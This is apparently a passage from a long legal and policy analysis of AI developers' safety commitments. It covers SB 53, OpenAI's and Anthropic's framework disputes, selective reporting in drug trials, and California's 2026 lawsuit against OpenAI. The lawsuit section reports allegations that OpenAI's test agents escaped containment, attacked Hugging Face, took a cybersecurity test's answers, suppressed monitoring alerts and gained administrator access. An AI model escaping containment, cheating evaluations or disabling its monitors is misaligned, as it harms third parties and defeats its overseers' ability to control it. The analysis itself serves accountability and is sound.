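In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court considered companies that had interpreted an ambiguous rule in their own favour. Government health programmes capped what they would pay pharmacies for a drug at its "usual and customary" price. SuperValu and Safeway gave many customers discounts but allegedly reported their higher list prices to the government. Whistleblowers sued under the False Claims Act, which punishes people who knowingly submit false claims for government money.

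An appeals court had ruled for the companies because their reading of "usual and customary" was objectively reasonable. On that view, the companies could win with an interpretation a lawyer came up with years later, whatever they had believed when they submitted the claims.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It focused on what the companies thought when they submitted the claims, including whether they knew of a substantial risk that the claims were false and submitted them anyway. Justice Clarence Thomas compared them to a driver who sees a sign reading "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". The driver might not learn much from the sign alone. But if a police officer had told the driver that morning that anything over 50 miles per hour was unreasonable, the driver could not claim ignorance after going 80.

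In the case of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's internal records would matter more under this approach than the grammar of its table. Drafts from early 2025 would strongly support the company's account if they showed that it always intended the autonomy condition. A launch plan from January 2026 that listed the misalignment safeguards as mandatory, followed by a message asking how to avoid them, would be very damaging, but neither kind of document is public.

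OpenAI published its interpretation in the system card before the Midas Project's accusation, so it didn't invent the reading in response to critics. That slightly favours OpenAI. But the rule concerns use inside the company, and OpenAI wrote in the same card that employees were already using the model. It may therefore have published this interpretation only after the rule should have taken effect.

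SuperValu wouldn't control a case under SB 53, because the False Claims Act requires knowledge and California's law doesn't. SuperValu could apply directly if a developer billed the federal government for a model while falsely certifying that it had followed its framework. Under SB 53, a company's actual belief matters mainly to whether a statement qualifies for the good-faith exception. That exception doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework, so a court considering that allegation would have to decide what the rule meant even if everyone at OpenAI was sincere.

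### Who should bear the ambiguity?

When contract language has two reasonable meanings and other methods of interpretation don't settle the matter, courts prefer the meaning that is worse for the party who wrote it. This old rule is in section 1654 of California's Civil Code, and courts often use it against insurance companies. The party who wrote the text could easily have made it clear. Without the rule, that party could also draft loosely and choose the more convenient meaning once a dispute began.

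Both reasons apply to safety frameworks. OpenAI wrote every word of its rule, and nobody outside the company could correct it. The framework also gives the company's Safety Advisory Group the final decision when it is unclear whether a model is covered, which is sensible for internal decisions. But SB 53's duty to comply would mean little if courts had to accept the decision of an accused developer's committee.

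The comparison with contracts is limited because no other party bargained or paid for a framework, and because SB 53 imposes penalties, whereas contract cases mostly concern compensation. When the state punishes someone, courts usually consider whether that person had fair notice of the rule, and in criminal cases they resolve serious ambiguity in the defendant's favour. But a company that wrote the rule has a weaker fair notice objection, since it was better placed than anyone else to know what the rule meant.

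A more serious objection is that interpreting ambiguity against developers punishes those that make specific commitments. OpenAI got into trouble because it had listed a safeguard, a level of ability and a type of deployment. The Midas Project would have had nothing to quote from a company that had promised only "appropriate" measures. Developers can avoid this risk by keeping their detailed policy separate from their legal framework, as Anthropic does. OpenAI made a similar division three months after the Codex dispute, though the dispute may not have caused the change, because OpenAI also designed the new document for the European Union's rules.

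The best compromise would depend on when the developer clarified the rule. A court should usually accept any reasonable clarification the developer made public before acting on the rule, but it should choose the stricter reading if the developer disclosed its preferred meaning only on or after the day the rule applied. Developers could then write detailed rules without fearing every drafting error, but they would have to correct errors before benefiting from them. This would not fix frameworks that are vague from the start, which lawmakers could address by requiring more detail.

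The California Legislature already made corrections easy by giving developers 30 days to publish a material change. If OpenAI's February note materially changed the rule, and the Preparedness Framework was then its framework under SB 53, OpenAI should have published a modified version by early March. To avoid that conclusion, OpenAI has to maintain that the note only explained what the rule had always meant.

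### A late change at Anthropic

Anthropic took a different approach in May 2025, before SB 53 existed. It amended its Responsible Scaling Policy eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it would apply its stricter "ASL-3" security standard. After the change, the standard no longer required protection against theft of the model by "sophisticated insiders", which included employees with persistent access to systems that process the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

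Anthropic presented the change as minor. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, publicly disagreed, arguing that a company shouldn't lower its security requirements just before it has to meet them. He also noted that outsiders didn't know how many employees had such access, and that Anthropic hadn't explained which systems it meant. The change could have exempted a handful of engineers or a large part of the staff.

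Anthropic's method was better for accountability in one respect, because it changed the text before the release. Readers could compare the two versions and criticise the difference, as Greenblatt did. OpenAI kept its text but announced a different interpretation of it, so readers had to argue about whether anything had changed. But once Anthropic had narrowed its standard, nobody could accuse it of failing to meet the old one.

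SB 53 would not have stopped such a change, because it lets a developer amend its framework just before a launch and publish its reasons afterwards. A required notice period before changes take effect would be more useful to the public than a better explanation a month later. The notice requirement would need an exception for urgent changes that make a rule stricter.

### A commitment an outsider could check

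OpenAI's disputed rule is a good one to rewrite because it was mainly a drafting problem. An enforceable version has to state what triggers the rule, what the company must do, what happens if nobody knows how autonomous the model is, and what outsiders will see. The numbers below are illustrative, except the 30-minute limit, which comes from the monitoring rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

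> Once we treat a model as High in cybersecurity, for any reason, no more than 20 employees may use it until an automated system monitors every session in which it uses tools. If the system flags a possible security breach and staff cannot rule it out within 30 minutes, they will stop the session. This rule applies whether or not the model has shown long-range autonomy. On the day we release the model, we will publish the date we first treated it as High, the date full monitoring began, the largest number of employees who used it between those dates, and the number of flagged sessions in which staff missed the 30-minute limit. Changes to this rule take effect 30 days after we publish them and do not apply to models already in use.

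An outsider could check this commitment without interpreting an adjective. The developer has broken it if the figures don't appear on release day, if 300 employees used the model before full monitoring began, or if staff let two flagged sessions run past the limit. A dishonest company could publish false figures, but those would be plainly false statements, which are much easier to punish than vague ones.

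OpenAI could make its own preferred policy just as clear by replacing the sentence on autonomy with "This rule applies unless an outside evaluator has found that the model completes fewer than half the tasks in a named test of long-range autonomy." That would exempt less autonomous models, as OpenAI says it intended, but an untested model would still need the safeguards. Critics who considered the test too easy or the threshold too high could object before the release.

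Precise rules have drawbacks. A limit of 20 employees might stop making sense as companies change how they work, and OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. But developers can amend such rules with notice, and OpenAI has already adopted much of their substance. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that it monitors "all internal deployments that use tools".

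## How do science and medicine treat selective reporting?

Like an AI developer, a drug company that tests its own product designs the test, holds the data and earns more if the results look good. Medicine has dealt with selective reporting for decades, mainly through public registers of trials and misconduct rules for scientists. In one well-known case, American prosecutors also treated a misleading account of a drug trial as a crime.

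### The federal definition of misconduct

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is the country's largest public funder of medical research, and its Office of Research Integrity oversees how universities and other funding recipients handle accusations against their researchers. HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), which governs accusations received since January 1, 2026, defines research misconduct as fabrication (making up results), falsification or plagiarism. Falsification includes "changing or omitting data or results such that the research is not accurately represented". Scientists can therefore falsify research even when every number they report is true, if they misrepresent the research by omitting other results.

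Suppose a university team with a federal health grant had run the invented test of 500 attempts, asking about viruses instead of bombs. If the team published the 4 successes in 400 English attempts as the model's failure rate without mentioning the other 100, that would look like falsification. If it put the bad figure in an appendix and wrote a favorable summary, it would have omitted nothing, so the definition probably wouldn't cover this selective emphasis.

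A finding of misconduct requires that the conduct depart significantly from the accepted practices of the research community, that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and that the evidence make the accusation more likely true than not. HHS defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. A researcher who suspected that the missing attempts would change the result, and published anyway, could be reckless. One who never thought to ask about them would only be careless, which isn't misconduct. SB 53 is stricter here, since carelessness can be enough.

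The definition of misconduct excludes honest error and differences of opinion. HHS proposed a definition of honest error but dropped it after most people who commented on it called it unnecessary, so universities have to judge honest error case by case. Universities carry the burden of proving misconduct and must give due consideration to credible evidence of honest error.

The rule also makes it risky to hide the data. If a researcher deliberately destroys the relevant records after learning of an accusation, or claims to have them but refuses to hand them over, that counts as evidence of misconduct. Critics of a system card have no such rule to rely on, so the developer can decline to show them the test logs.

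### Why a system card falls outside the rule

The HHS rule applies to biomedical and behavioural research that the US Public Health Service funds or has been asked to fund. Other federal agencies have similar rules for research they fund. An AI developer normally tests its models with its own money, so it could leave 100 bad attempts out of a system card without committing research misconduct under these rules.

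The rule can apply to a company, since it expressly covers industrial laboratories and defines research to include an "evaluation". If a developer took a federal health grant to study whether its model helps people do virology, the rule would cover that study. The rule would still fit a system card badly. The accused must be an individual, but a system card is often the work of a large staff, with no named author for each claim. The institution must also investigate first, so the developer would be investigating its own employees.

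Journals and conferences can act whether or not a grant funded the research. An editor can demand the original plan for a study, refuse a paper, publish a correction or retract an article. The HHS rule lets universities warn editors about unreliable data while an investigation is still confidential. Conferences can also set conditions for papers, and the proposal for reproducibility standards at NeurIPS would do this for papers about AI safety. But editors have power only over authors who want to publish with them. A developer can put a system card on its own website without an editor's approval, and only the developer can retract it.

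### Spin and trial registers

Most misleading reports of drug trials don't involve fraud. Boutron and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes*, measured how often authors presented disappointing trials favourably. Among 616 published reports, they found 72 in which the main result was clearly not statistically significant. They counted as "spin" any way of reporting that made the treatment look beneficial despite that result or distracted readers from it, whatever the author's motive.

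Spin appeared in the conclusions of 42 of the 72 abstracts (58%) and in 13 of the titles. Many doctors read only the abstract. Authors typically stressed a secondary result, a favourable subgroup or an improvement over time in both groups. All of these papers were published in journals, so editors and reviewers had let the spin pass. The sample is small and old, and judging spin takes some interpretation, but the study shows that selective emphasis was common among ordinary researchers who broke no rule.

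Registering trials makes it easier to catch one kind of spin, switching to a more flattering outcome. Before a trial starts, its sponsor enters the main features in a public database, including the primary outcome (the main result by which the trial will be judged), the secondary outcomes and when the researchers will measure them. The database keeps dated copies of every change, so anyone can later compare the entry with the published article. The leading medical journals have required registration since 2005 as a condition of publication. A US law of 2007 requires it for most trials of drugs and medical devices beyond the earliest phase. The law also generally requires sponsors to post results on the federal website ClinicalTrials.gov within a year after they finish measuring the primary outcome, whether or not a journal publishes them.

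Many sponsors miss the deadline. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Only 41% had posted results on time, and 64% had posted them at all. Companies did better than universities. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not fined anyone when the study came out. Even so, the register let the researchers work out which results were missing, which nobody can do for AI evaluations.

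### The Actimmune press release

In 2000, the American company InterMune began a trial of its drug Actimmune in people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal disease that scars the lungs. The drug was already approved for two rare childhood diseases, but the market for this one was far larger, and treatment cost about $50,000 per patient per year. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2013), which presents the prosecution's account, describes what followed in the most detail.

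Patients received either the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor the researchers knew which. InterMune fixed its goals, called endpoints, before anyone saw the results. The main endpoint was survival without the disease getting worse. The trial also had ten secondary endpoints, of which overall survival ranked seventh, and eight exploratory ones. It missed its main endpoint and all ten secondary ones.

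Michael Crager, the company's chief biostatistician, noticed that somewhat fewer patients had died on the drug, and suggested this might justify a new trial. He also looked at patients with relatively good lung function. W. Scott Harkonen, the chief executive, then ordered further analyses. He had Crager divide the patients into mild, moderate and severe cases, using definitions InterMune chose, and combine the mild and moderate groups.

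| Analysis | When InterMune chose it | Result | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survival without worsening disease | Before seeing the data, as the main endpoint | No significant effect | 0.52 |
| Survival, all patients | Before seeing the data, as the seventh secondary endpoint | 40% fewer deaths | 0.084 |
| Survival, patients with better lung function | After seeing the data | Fewer deaths | 0.024 |
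| Survival, mild and moderate cases combined | After seeing the data, on the third attempt | 6 of 126 died on the drug, 21 of 128 on placebo | 0.004 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least that large if the drug does nothing. InterMune had set its threshold for statistical significance at 0.05. A p-value means little unless the reader knows how many comparisons the researchers made. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing each test by luck, its chance of passing at least one of *k* independent tests is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. For the trial's 19 planned endpoints, that is about 62%. The true figure is lower because the endpoints overlapped, but InterMune then added subgroups. Thomas Fleming, who chaired the outside committee monitoring the trial, told the jury that reading a p-value without knowing the number of comparisons was like judging a marksman by one hit without asking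 how many shots he had fired.

A p-value of 0.004 stays below 0.05 after a simple correction for 12 comparisons, which multiplies it to 0.048, but not after a correction for 13. Even that calculation makes the result look stronger than it is, because no correction can count the subgroups a company would have tried next if the third attempt had failed. The results for the remaining patients, the severe cases, were also a warning sign, because those on the drug died at a higher rate than those on placebo.

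In August 2002, InterMune issued a press release headlined "InterMune Announces Phase III Data Demonstrating Survival Benefit of Actimmune in IPF". Below the headline, the company claimed that the drug "Reduces Mortality by 70% in Patients with Mild to Moderate Disease". It reported a p-value of 0.004 and predicted peak sales of $400 million to $500 million a year. InterMune admitted in the release that the trial had missed its main endpoint, but did not mention the ten missed secondary endpoints, or that it had defined the mild-to-moderate group only after looking at the data.

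Harkonen had heard from Fleming, from the company's chief medical officer and from an official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the survival result was unreliable. He kept the release away from InterMune's clinical and statistical staff. According to testimony, he had said that Crager would "cut that data and slice it" until they got the results they wanted.

A jury convicted him in 2009 of wire fraud (using electronic communications to carry out a scheme to deceive) but acquitted him of misbranding the drug. Prosecutors wanted ten years in prison. The judge, who could not identify anyone the release had harmed, gave him three years' probation, with six months of home confinement, and a $20,000 fine. The government also barred him from federal health programmes for five years, according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Conviction and Sentence in InterMune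 Pharmaceutical Marketing Fraud Case* (2013). A later trial designed for patients with mild to moderate disease found no benefit from the drug.

### Why accurate numbers were no defence

The figures in the press release were correct. Six of 126 patients in one group and 21 of 128 in the other had died, and the p-value of 0.004 was calculated correctly. Harkonen argued on appeal that he had drawn a scientific conclusion that others could disagree with.

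The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this in *United States v. W. Harkonen* (2013), holding that a misleading statement can be fraudulent even if it isn't "literally false". The judges noted that nearly everyone involved in the trial had testified that the release misrepresented its results. The issue was how Harkonen had presented his scientific methods, not the methods themselves. One of InterMune's statisticians had called unplanned analyses "good science" for suggesting new hypotheses, but said he winced when he read the release because it overstated how conclusive the results were.

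The release was misleading because readers would assume the p-value came from a comparison chosen before the researchers looked at the data, which is what "statistically significant" normally suggests in a report of a controlled trial. Readers also had no public data to check this. If InterMune had added one sentence explaining that it found the effect in a group it defined after looking at the data, the release would have been much harder to call fraudulent, even with every number unchanged.

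The word "demonstrating" in the headline was a separate problem. The trial judge thought the jury could have found the headline untrue, because the clinical trial had not demonstrated a survival benefit. The numbers were accurate but didn't support the conclusion, so the case is a less clear example of a true but misleading statement than people often suggest.

### Did the prosecution punish a scientific opinion?

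Many scientists found the conviction alarming. Steven Goodman, an epidemiologist whom Harkonen paid as a consultant, asked in *Nature*, "How high does probability have to be before you're thrown in jail?" He was worried because researchers constantly look for unplanned patterns in their data, and medicine needs them to. The philosopher Deborah Mayo quotes his remark and disagrees with it in *Bad statistics* (Error Statistics, 2013).

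Nathan Schachtman, a lawyer who helped write a brief supporting Harkonen, objected to the prosecution in Schachtman Law's *Further Musings on U.S. v. Harkonen*. He wrote of "epistemic crimes" because the government had prosecuted a man for writing "demonstrated" about results it considered inconclusive. He added that many federal judges let expert witnesses testify under oath to conclusions with weaker support. Harkonen's claim did have some support. The journal article on the trial, which Schachtman Law quotes, reported that among patients who kept to their treatment, 5% died on the drug and 14% on placebo (p = 0.02).

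Patti Zettler replied in Stanford Law School's *U.S. v. Harkonen* (2013) that ordinary scientists had little to fear, because wire fraud requires an intent to deceive and the evidence of intent in this case was unusually strong. Harkonen was a chief executive with a drug to sell, and he had kept the experts away from the press release and ignored what they told him. Zettler also noted that the journal article described the same trial far more cautiously than the press release did.

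The appeals court answered that "genuine debates of any sort are, by definition, not fraudulent". That is true, but it doesn't much help a researcher predict whether a prosecutor will consider a debate genuine. Harkonen made the question harder to settle by presenting his best expert evidence only at sentencing, after the jury had decided.

On balance, the reply is stronger than the objection. The jury had to decide only whether Harkonen meant to mislead readers about what the clinical trial had found, not whether Actimmune worked. But the reply depends heavily on the remarks and secrecy revealed in court. If someone who sincerely believed the headline had written it, the press release would have been just as misleading but probably not a crime. How far free-speech law protects scientific conclusions as opinion is a separate question.

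Harkonen's supporters also accused the government of inconsistency. In a case about the cold remedy Zicam, it had argued that a company might have to tell investors about reports of harm even if they weren't statistically significant. By the same reasoning, his supporters argued, Harkonen should have been free to announce a benefit on similarly weak evidence. Mayo answers that weak evidence can be a good reason to warn people about a possible harm without being good enough to announce that a drug saves lives. She adds that companies often take a standard that regulators relaxed for the sake of caution and later use it to argue for less caution. Similarly, a few worrying test runs of an AI model may be worth disclosing although they prove nothing, but a few reassuring ones don't demonstrate that the model is safe.

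The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and President Trump pardoned Harkonen in January 2021. The White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary Regarding Executive Grants of Clemency* (2021) described the offence as "a misleading caption in a press release" but didn't mention the omissions in the text below the caption. The pardon didn't overturn the appeals court's reasoning, but the judges had marked their decision as non-precedential, so other courts are free to ignore it.

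### Leaving out the rat study

Investors can sue over selective reporting without proving a crime. Arena Pharmaceuticals was developing a weight-loss drug, lorcaserin. By February 2007, it knew that rats taking the drug were developing tumours, including breast and brain cancer. Arena believed a hormone caused the tumours through a process that wasn't relevant to humans. The FDA let the human trials continue but asked for updates every two months, a request that Arena's chief executive later called "highly unusual".

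In March 2009, he told investors that he was confident of approval, partly because of "all the animal studies that have been completed". Arena made similar statements that year and said nothing about the rats. In September 2010, the FDA published its concerns, and Arena's shares fell 40% in a day.

A lower court dismissed the investors' lawsuit as a scientific disagreement between Arena and the FDA. In *Carl Schwartz v. Arena Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (usually cited as *Schueneman v. Arena*), Judge Bybee (2016) reversed the dismissal, writing for the appeals court that had upheld Harkonen's conviction. Arena could have not mentioned its animal studies, or said that it was answering the FDA's questions and expected the data to support the drug. Once it cited the animal studies as a reason for confidence, it couldn't leave out the one that had raised concerns.

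The judges called it a close case. They decided that the investors had alleged enough for the lawsuit to continue, including enough to suggest scienter, but did not decide whether Arena had committed fraud.

Arena's explanation of the tumours may have been reasonable. Independent pathologists later concluded that it had reported too many of them, and the FDA approved lorcaserin in 2012. (In 2020, the agency asked the drug's maker to withdraw it after a longer trial found slightly more cancer among people taking it.) Bybee held that the dispute over the rat tumours mattered to investors regardless of who was right, because it affected whether and when the FDA would approve the drug.

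The investors who sued Sanofi, in the case described earlier, lost even though Sanofi, like Arena, had kept quiet about a regulator's doubts. The cases differ mostly because Sanofi expressed general optimism, while Arena made a factual claim about all its animal studies. An AI developer would take a risk similar to Arena's if it wrote that "all our biology evaluations support release" while arguing with a government testing institute about one that didn't. "We believe the evidence as a whole supports release" would be legally safer but less informative.

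Critics also need to know what the full data show. Investors in another company, Nektar Therapeutics, claimed that it had made an early trial look better by including an unrepresentative result. They lost in 2022, partly because they could not adequately explain what the trial would have shown without that result, according to Cooley's *In re Nektar Therapeutics* (2022). The Arena investors had the FDA's published documents. Someone who suspects that a system card leaves out bad runs will usually have the same difficulty as the Nektar investors in showing what the results would have been without the selective reporting.

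### Applying these lessons to AI evaluations

The main lesson from Actimmune applies directly to AI. A developer that tried eight ways of measuring how often a model deceives users and reported the lowest rate could avoid misleading readers by adding one sentence, even if no law or journal required it: "We tried eight methods, which gave rates from 2% to 11%, and we report the lowest here."

Other parts of the medical system have no counterpart in AI reporting. A drug trial has a main endpoint, and everyone can see when the trial misses it, but a system card may describe dozens of evaluations without naming any as decisive. When Mythos 5.1 scored above the level Anthropic had set as notable on both virology tasks, there was no agreed rule for how much that should count. Anthropic did at least publish both scores, whereas InterMune's press release left out the secondary endpoints its trial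 had missed. Before system cards could have something like a main endpoint, specialists would have to agree on which tests matter and what result counts as failing.

Repeating a test also takes an AI developer much less time and effort. InterMune needed two years and hundreds of patients for one trial, so it could only reanalyse the data it had. A developer can change the prompt or the model version and run an evaluation again the same afternoon. Meta even made 27 private entries on a chatbot leaderboard. But because tests are so easy to repeat, an outsider with proper access could also check a result in days.

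Medicine's usual test for statistical significance suits a company that has to prove an effect, but not a developer that wants to show a danger is absent, as in OpenAI's study of GPT-4 and biological weapons. A better approach is to estimate how common a harm could be, given the data, as researchers do when they study side effects.

There is no public register of AI evaluations either. Safety frameworks set some thresholds in advance, but developers don't publish a list of the tests they plan to run on a particular model, so they can leave out an evaluation that goes badly without readers knowing it was run. A register could require the developer to list the tests, the model version and the result that would cause concern, then report each result or explain why it is missing. Developers would object to revealing unreleased models to their competitors, though the entries could stay sealed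 until launch. It would be harder to keep the entries meaningful, because a model changes during development in ways that a drug does not. A developer would often have good reasons to replace a test halfway through, and someone would have to judge whether it did so for those reasons or to hide a bad result.

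## Which lawsuits and investigations test developers' safety assurances?

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public about how safely it tests its models. The suit is the most direct legal test so far of a leading developer's public statements about its own safety work. Bonta sued under an older consumer protection statute and public nuisance law, and made no separate claim under SB 53. Florida and eight other states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, and regulators have settled two smaller cases about accuracy figures that companies couldn't back up.

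### The Hugging Face incident

The California lawsuit grew out of an attack in July 2026. AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, left the closed environment where OpenAI was testing experimental models and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Fortune (2026) reports that they took the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them. The state alleges that about 700 agents took some 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

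The lawsuit depends more on what OpenAI knew about the attack than on the attack itself. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

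Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's statement may be accurate, but it could lead people to imagine 79 similar attacks.

Other states had already started investigating. In early August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told OpenAI to keep all its records of the attack and wrote that the company might have broken consumer protection law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Later that month, Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes the subject of the investigation as OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight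 and adequate safeguards". That accusation is about OpenAI's conduct, so the company could face it even if it had never published anything about safety.

### The assurances California calls misleading

Bonta goes further and alleges deception. The introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contrasts OpenAI's public assurances with what he says was happening inside the company. Two of the table's facts about monitoring come from accounts of later passages of the complaint, one by Headwaters Wire and the other in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

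| What OpenAI told the public, in the state's summary | What the state alleges |
| --- | --- |
| It tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight | For weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately removes or leaves out the safeguards of its public models when it trains and experiments with new ones |
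| It monitored its models robustly | It lacked the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for, and agents inside the company could suppress alerts and switch monitoring off |
| It tested models in environments strong enough to contain them | The environment was flawed, and in a separate incident agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems |

The state's best target is probably the phrase "constant oversight", because it makes a factual claim that someone or something was watching the agents all the time. If hundreds of agents attacked another company for more than two days and OpenAI learned of it from the victim, the oversight was either not constant or ineffective. OpenAI could answer that it was recording the activity but failed to spot the attack in the records. But most readers would take "oversight" to mean that somebody would notice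 an attack.

"Strict control and constant oversight" is the state's summary of what OpenAI said, and OpenAI may have put it more cautiously. A court would need the original sentence, its date and the surrounding text.

The state has a weaker case against the phrase "appropriate safeguards." The phrase has no clear boundary, and OpenAI has a reasonable explanation for removing some protections during tests, as Anthropic also does for its biology tests. The state would have to show either that readers took OpenAI's assurance to cover protections inside the experimental models or that the containment around those models was also inadequate, and it alleges both.

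The state's case on monitoring has a timing problem. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. But an assurance from June is misleading only if the weakness existed then. The later disclosures would be much stronger evidence if OpenAI repeated the assurance after learning of the weakness. In September, OpenAI told the public that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, which helps it defend statements made around that time.

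The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", meaning it has grounds to believe them but may not yet have direct proof. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Much of its case draws on what OpenAI has chosen to publish.

These accusations concern how OpenAI ran its tests. The state does not allege that OpenAI reported a wrong score or chose a flattering comparison, so the case won't settle whether the omissions that Reed and colleagues found in system cards are deceptive. But it could settle whether a developer has to be able to back up the adjectives it uses to describe its own procedures, which would be just as useful.

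### What is likely to deceive?

Bonta's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. To prove a practice fraudulent, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive members of the public. Unlike in an ordinary fraud case, it does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone, that anyone believed the statements, or that anyone lost money because of them.

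Courts, like the FTC, judge a statement by how a reasonable member of its audience would understand it, so a true statement can still be found misleading.

*People v. Johnson & Johnson*, which a California appeals court decided in 2022, shows how the test works for technical documents. The company sold surgical mesh for pelvic conditions. Its patient leaflets and instructions for surgeons listed some risks but left out serious long-term complications that the company knew about. Johnson & Johnson argued that surgeons already knew the risks, but the court disagreed and upheld penalties of $302 million, or $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

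The same court struck out the roughly $42 million of the original award that was for conversations between sales staff and doctors. The state had shown that the conversations took place but had no evidence of what the staff said. For AI developers, this makes system cards and blog posts riskier than unrecorded remarks on a press call.

OpenAI can reasonably argue that a misleading sentence about how it tests unreleased models may not affect which chatbot people choose, since someone who wants help with homework probably doesn't think about such testing. Also, many of those at risk from a runaway agent aren't customers who could be misled by marketing. Hugging Face, for example, was a victim of OpenAI's testing.

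The state's case is stronger if it focuses on business customers. A hospital that connects an OpenAI agent to its patient records has good reason to care whether OpenAI can tell when its agents misbehave. The state alleges that the assurances misled both customers and the public, so it can base its case on either group.

The state could also win on this claim without proving deception. Because the law bans "unlawful" practices, prosecutors can treat a breach of another law as unfair competition, and the state alleges that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. IBTimes UK mentions one such allegation, that OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. Developers would learn little from a judgment on that ground alone about what they may write in a safety report.

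### Why SB 53 is not one of the claims

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53, although that law expressly forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Several features of SB 53 would have made it awkward to use.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, covers too little. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials concluded in September that the Hugging Face attack did not reach the law's threshold for reporting an incident. A developer's loss of control over a model generally counts only if it kills or injures someone. That threshold doesn't apply to the law's ban on misleading statements, which a company can break without any incident. But the ban covers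 only statements about catastrophic risk, and OpenAI would have argued that its assurances were about ordinary computer security.

SB 53 also excuses statements that were honest and reasonable. The Unfair Competition Law has no such exception, so the state can avoid a long argument about what OpenAI's staff believed.

OpenAI created a third difficulty in May, when it made the looser Frontier Governance Framework its framework under SB 53. The state accuses OpenAI of failing to provide the monitoring promised in a different document, the Preparedness Framework, and by July breaking that promise may no longer have breached SB 53. The broken promise can still be evidence under the Unfair Competition Law. That law applies to any misleading statement a business makes to its customers, whatever the document is called, so separating voluntary commitments from legal ones doesn't fully protect a developer.

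SB 53 has a much higher maximum penalty per violation, and the state may still be able to add it to the case. The ban on unlawful practices could cover a breach of SB 53, and prosecutors often amend their complaints as they learn more. If the state doesn't add SB 53, this lawsuit could end without a court explaining what "materially false or misleading" means in that law.

### The nuisance claim and the remedies

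The second claim, public nuisance, doesn't require a misleading statement. A public nuisance unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or rights of a whole community or a considerable number of people, with smoke and polluted water as the classic examples. California argues that testing dangerous models without adequate containment endangers everyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that the possible harm outweighs the value of testing this way.

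California courts have extended nuisance law to products before, with mixed results. In 2017, an appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing that it was poisonous. The companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021, a judge in Orange County ruled for four drug companies that local governments had sued over opioid painkillers. The judge found no proof that the companies' marketing, even if some of it was misleading, had caused doctors to write improper prescriptions.

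The Hugging Face attack gives California a more direct link between conduct and harm than the opioid plaintiffs had. But the state's case is harder to make because most of the harm it describes, such as attacks on power grids or hospitals, hasn't happened. The state objects only to testing without adequate containment. OpenAI could reply that developers have to test dangerous abilities somewhere and that the world would be less safe if nobody did, which is true of testing in general but doesn't address the state's objection.

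Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, return money it obtained through unfair competition, give up profits from the conduct, and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, which is the nonprofit parent, and OpenAI Group PBC, its business.

The size of the penalty would depend almost entirely on how the court counted violations:

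| If the court counted | Violations | Maximum against both defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the four assurances in the first table once | 4 | $20,000 |
| Each admitted loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each of a million Californians who received a misleading statement | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

The last figure is only a theoretical maximum. Judges set the amount according to how serious the conduct was, how long it lasted, whether it was wilful and what the defendant can afford. The wilfulness factor is one reason for Bonta to allege that OpenAI acted "knowingly", although he can win without proving it.

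A court order to change its practices could matter more to OpenAI than the money. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. OpenAI has already promised both, but after a court order, failing to deliver them would itself be a violation, regardless of what the public had understood by "robust".

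### OpenAI's reply

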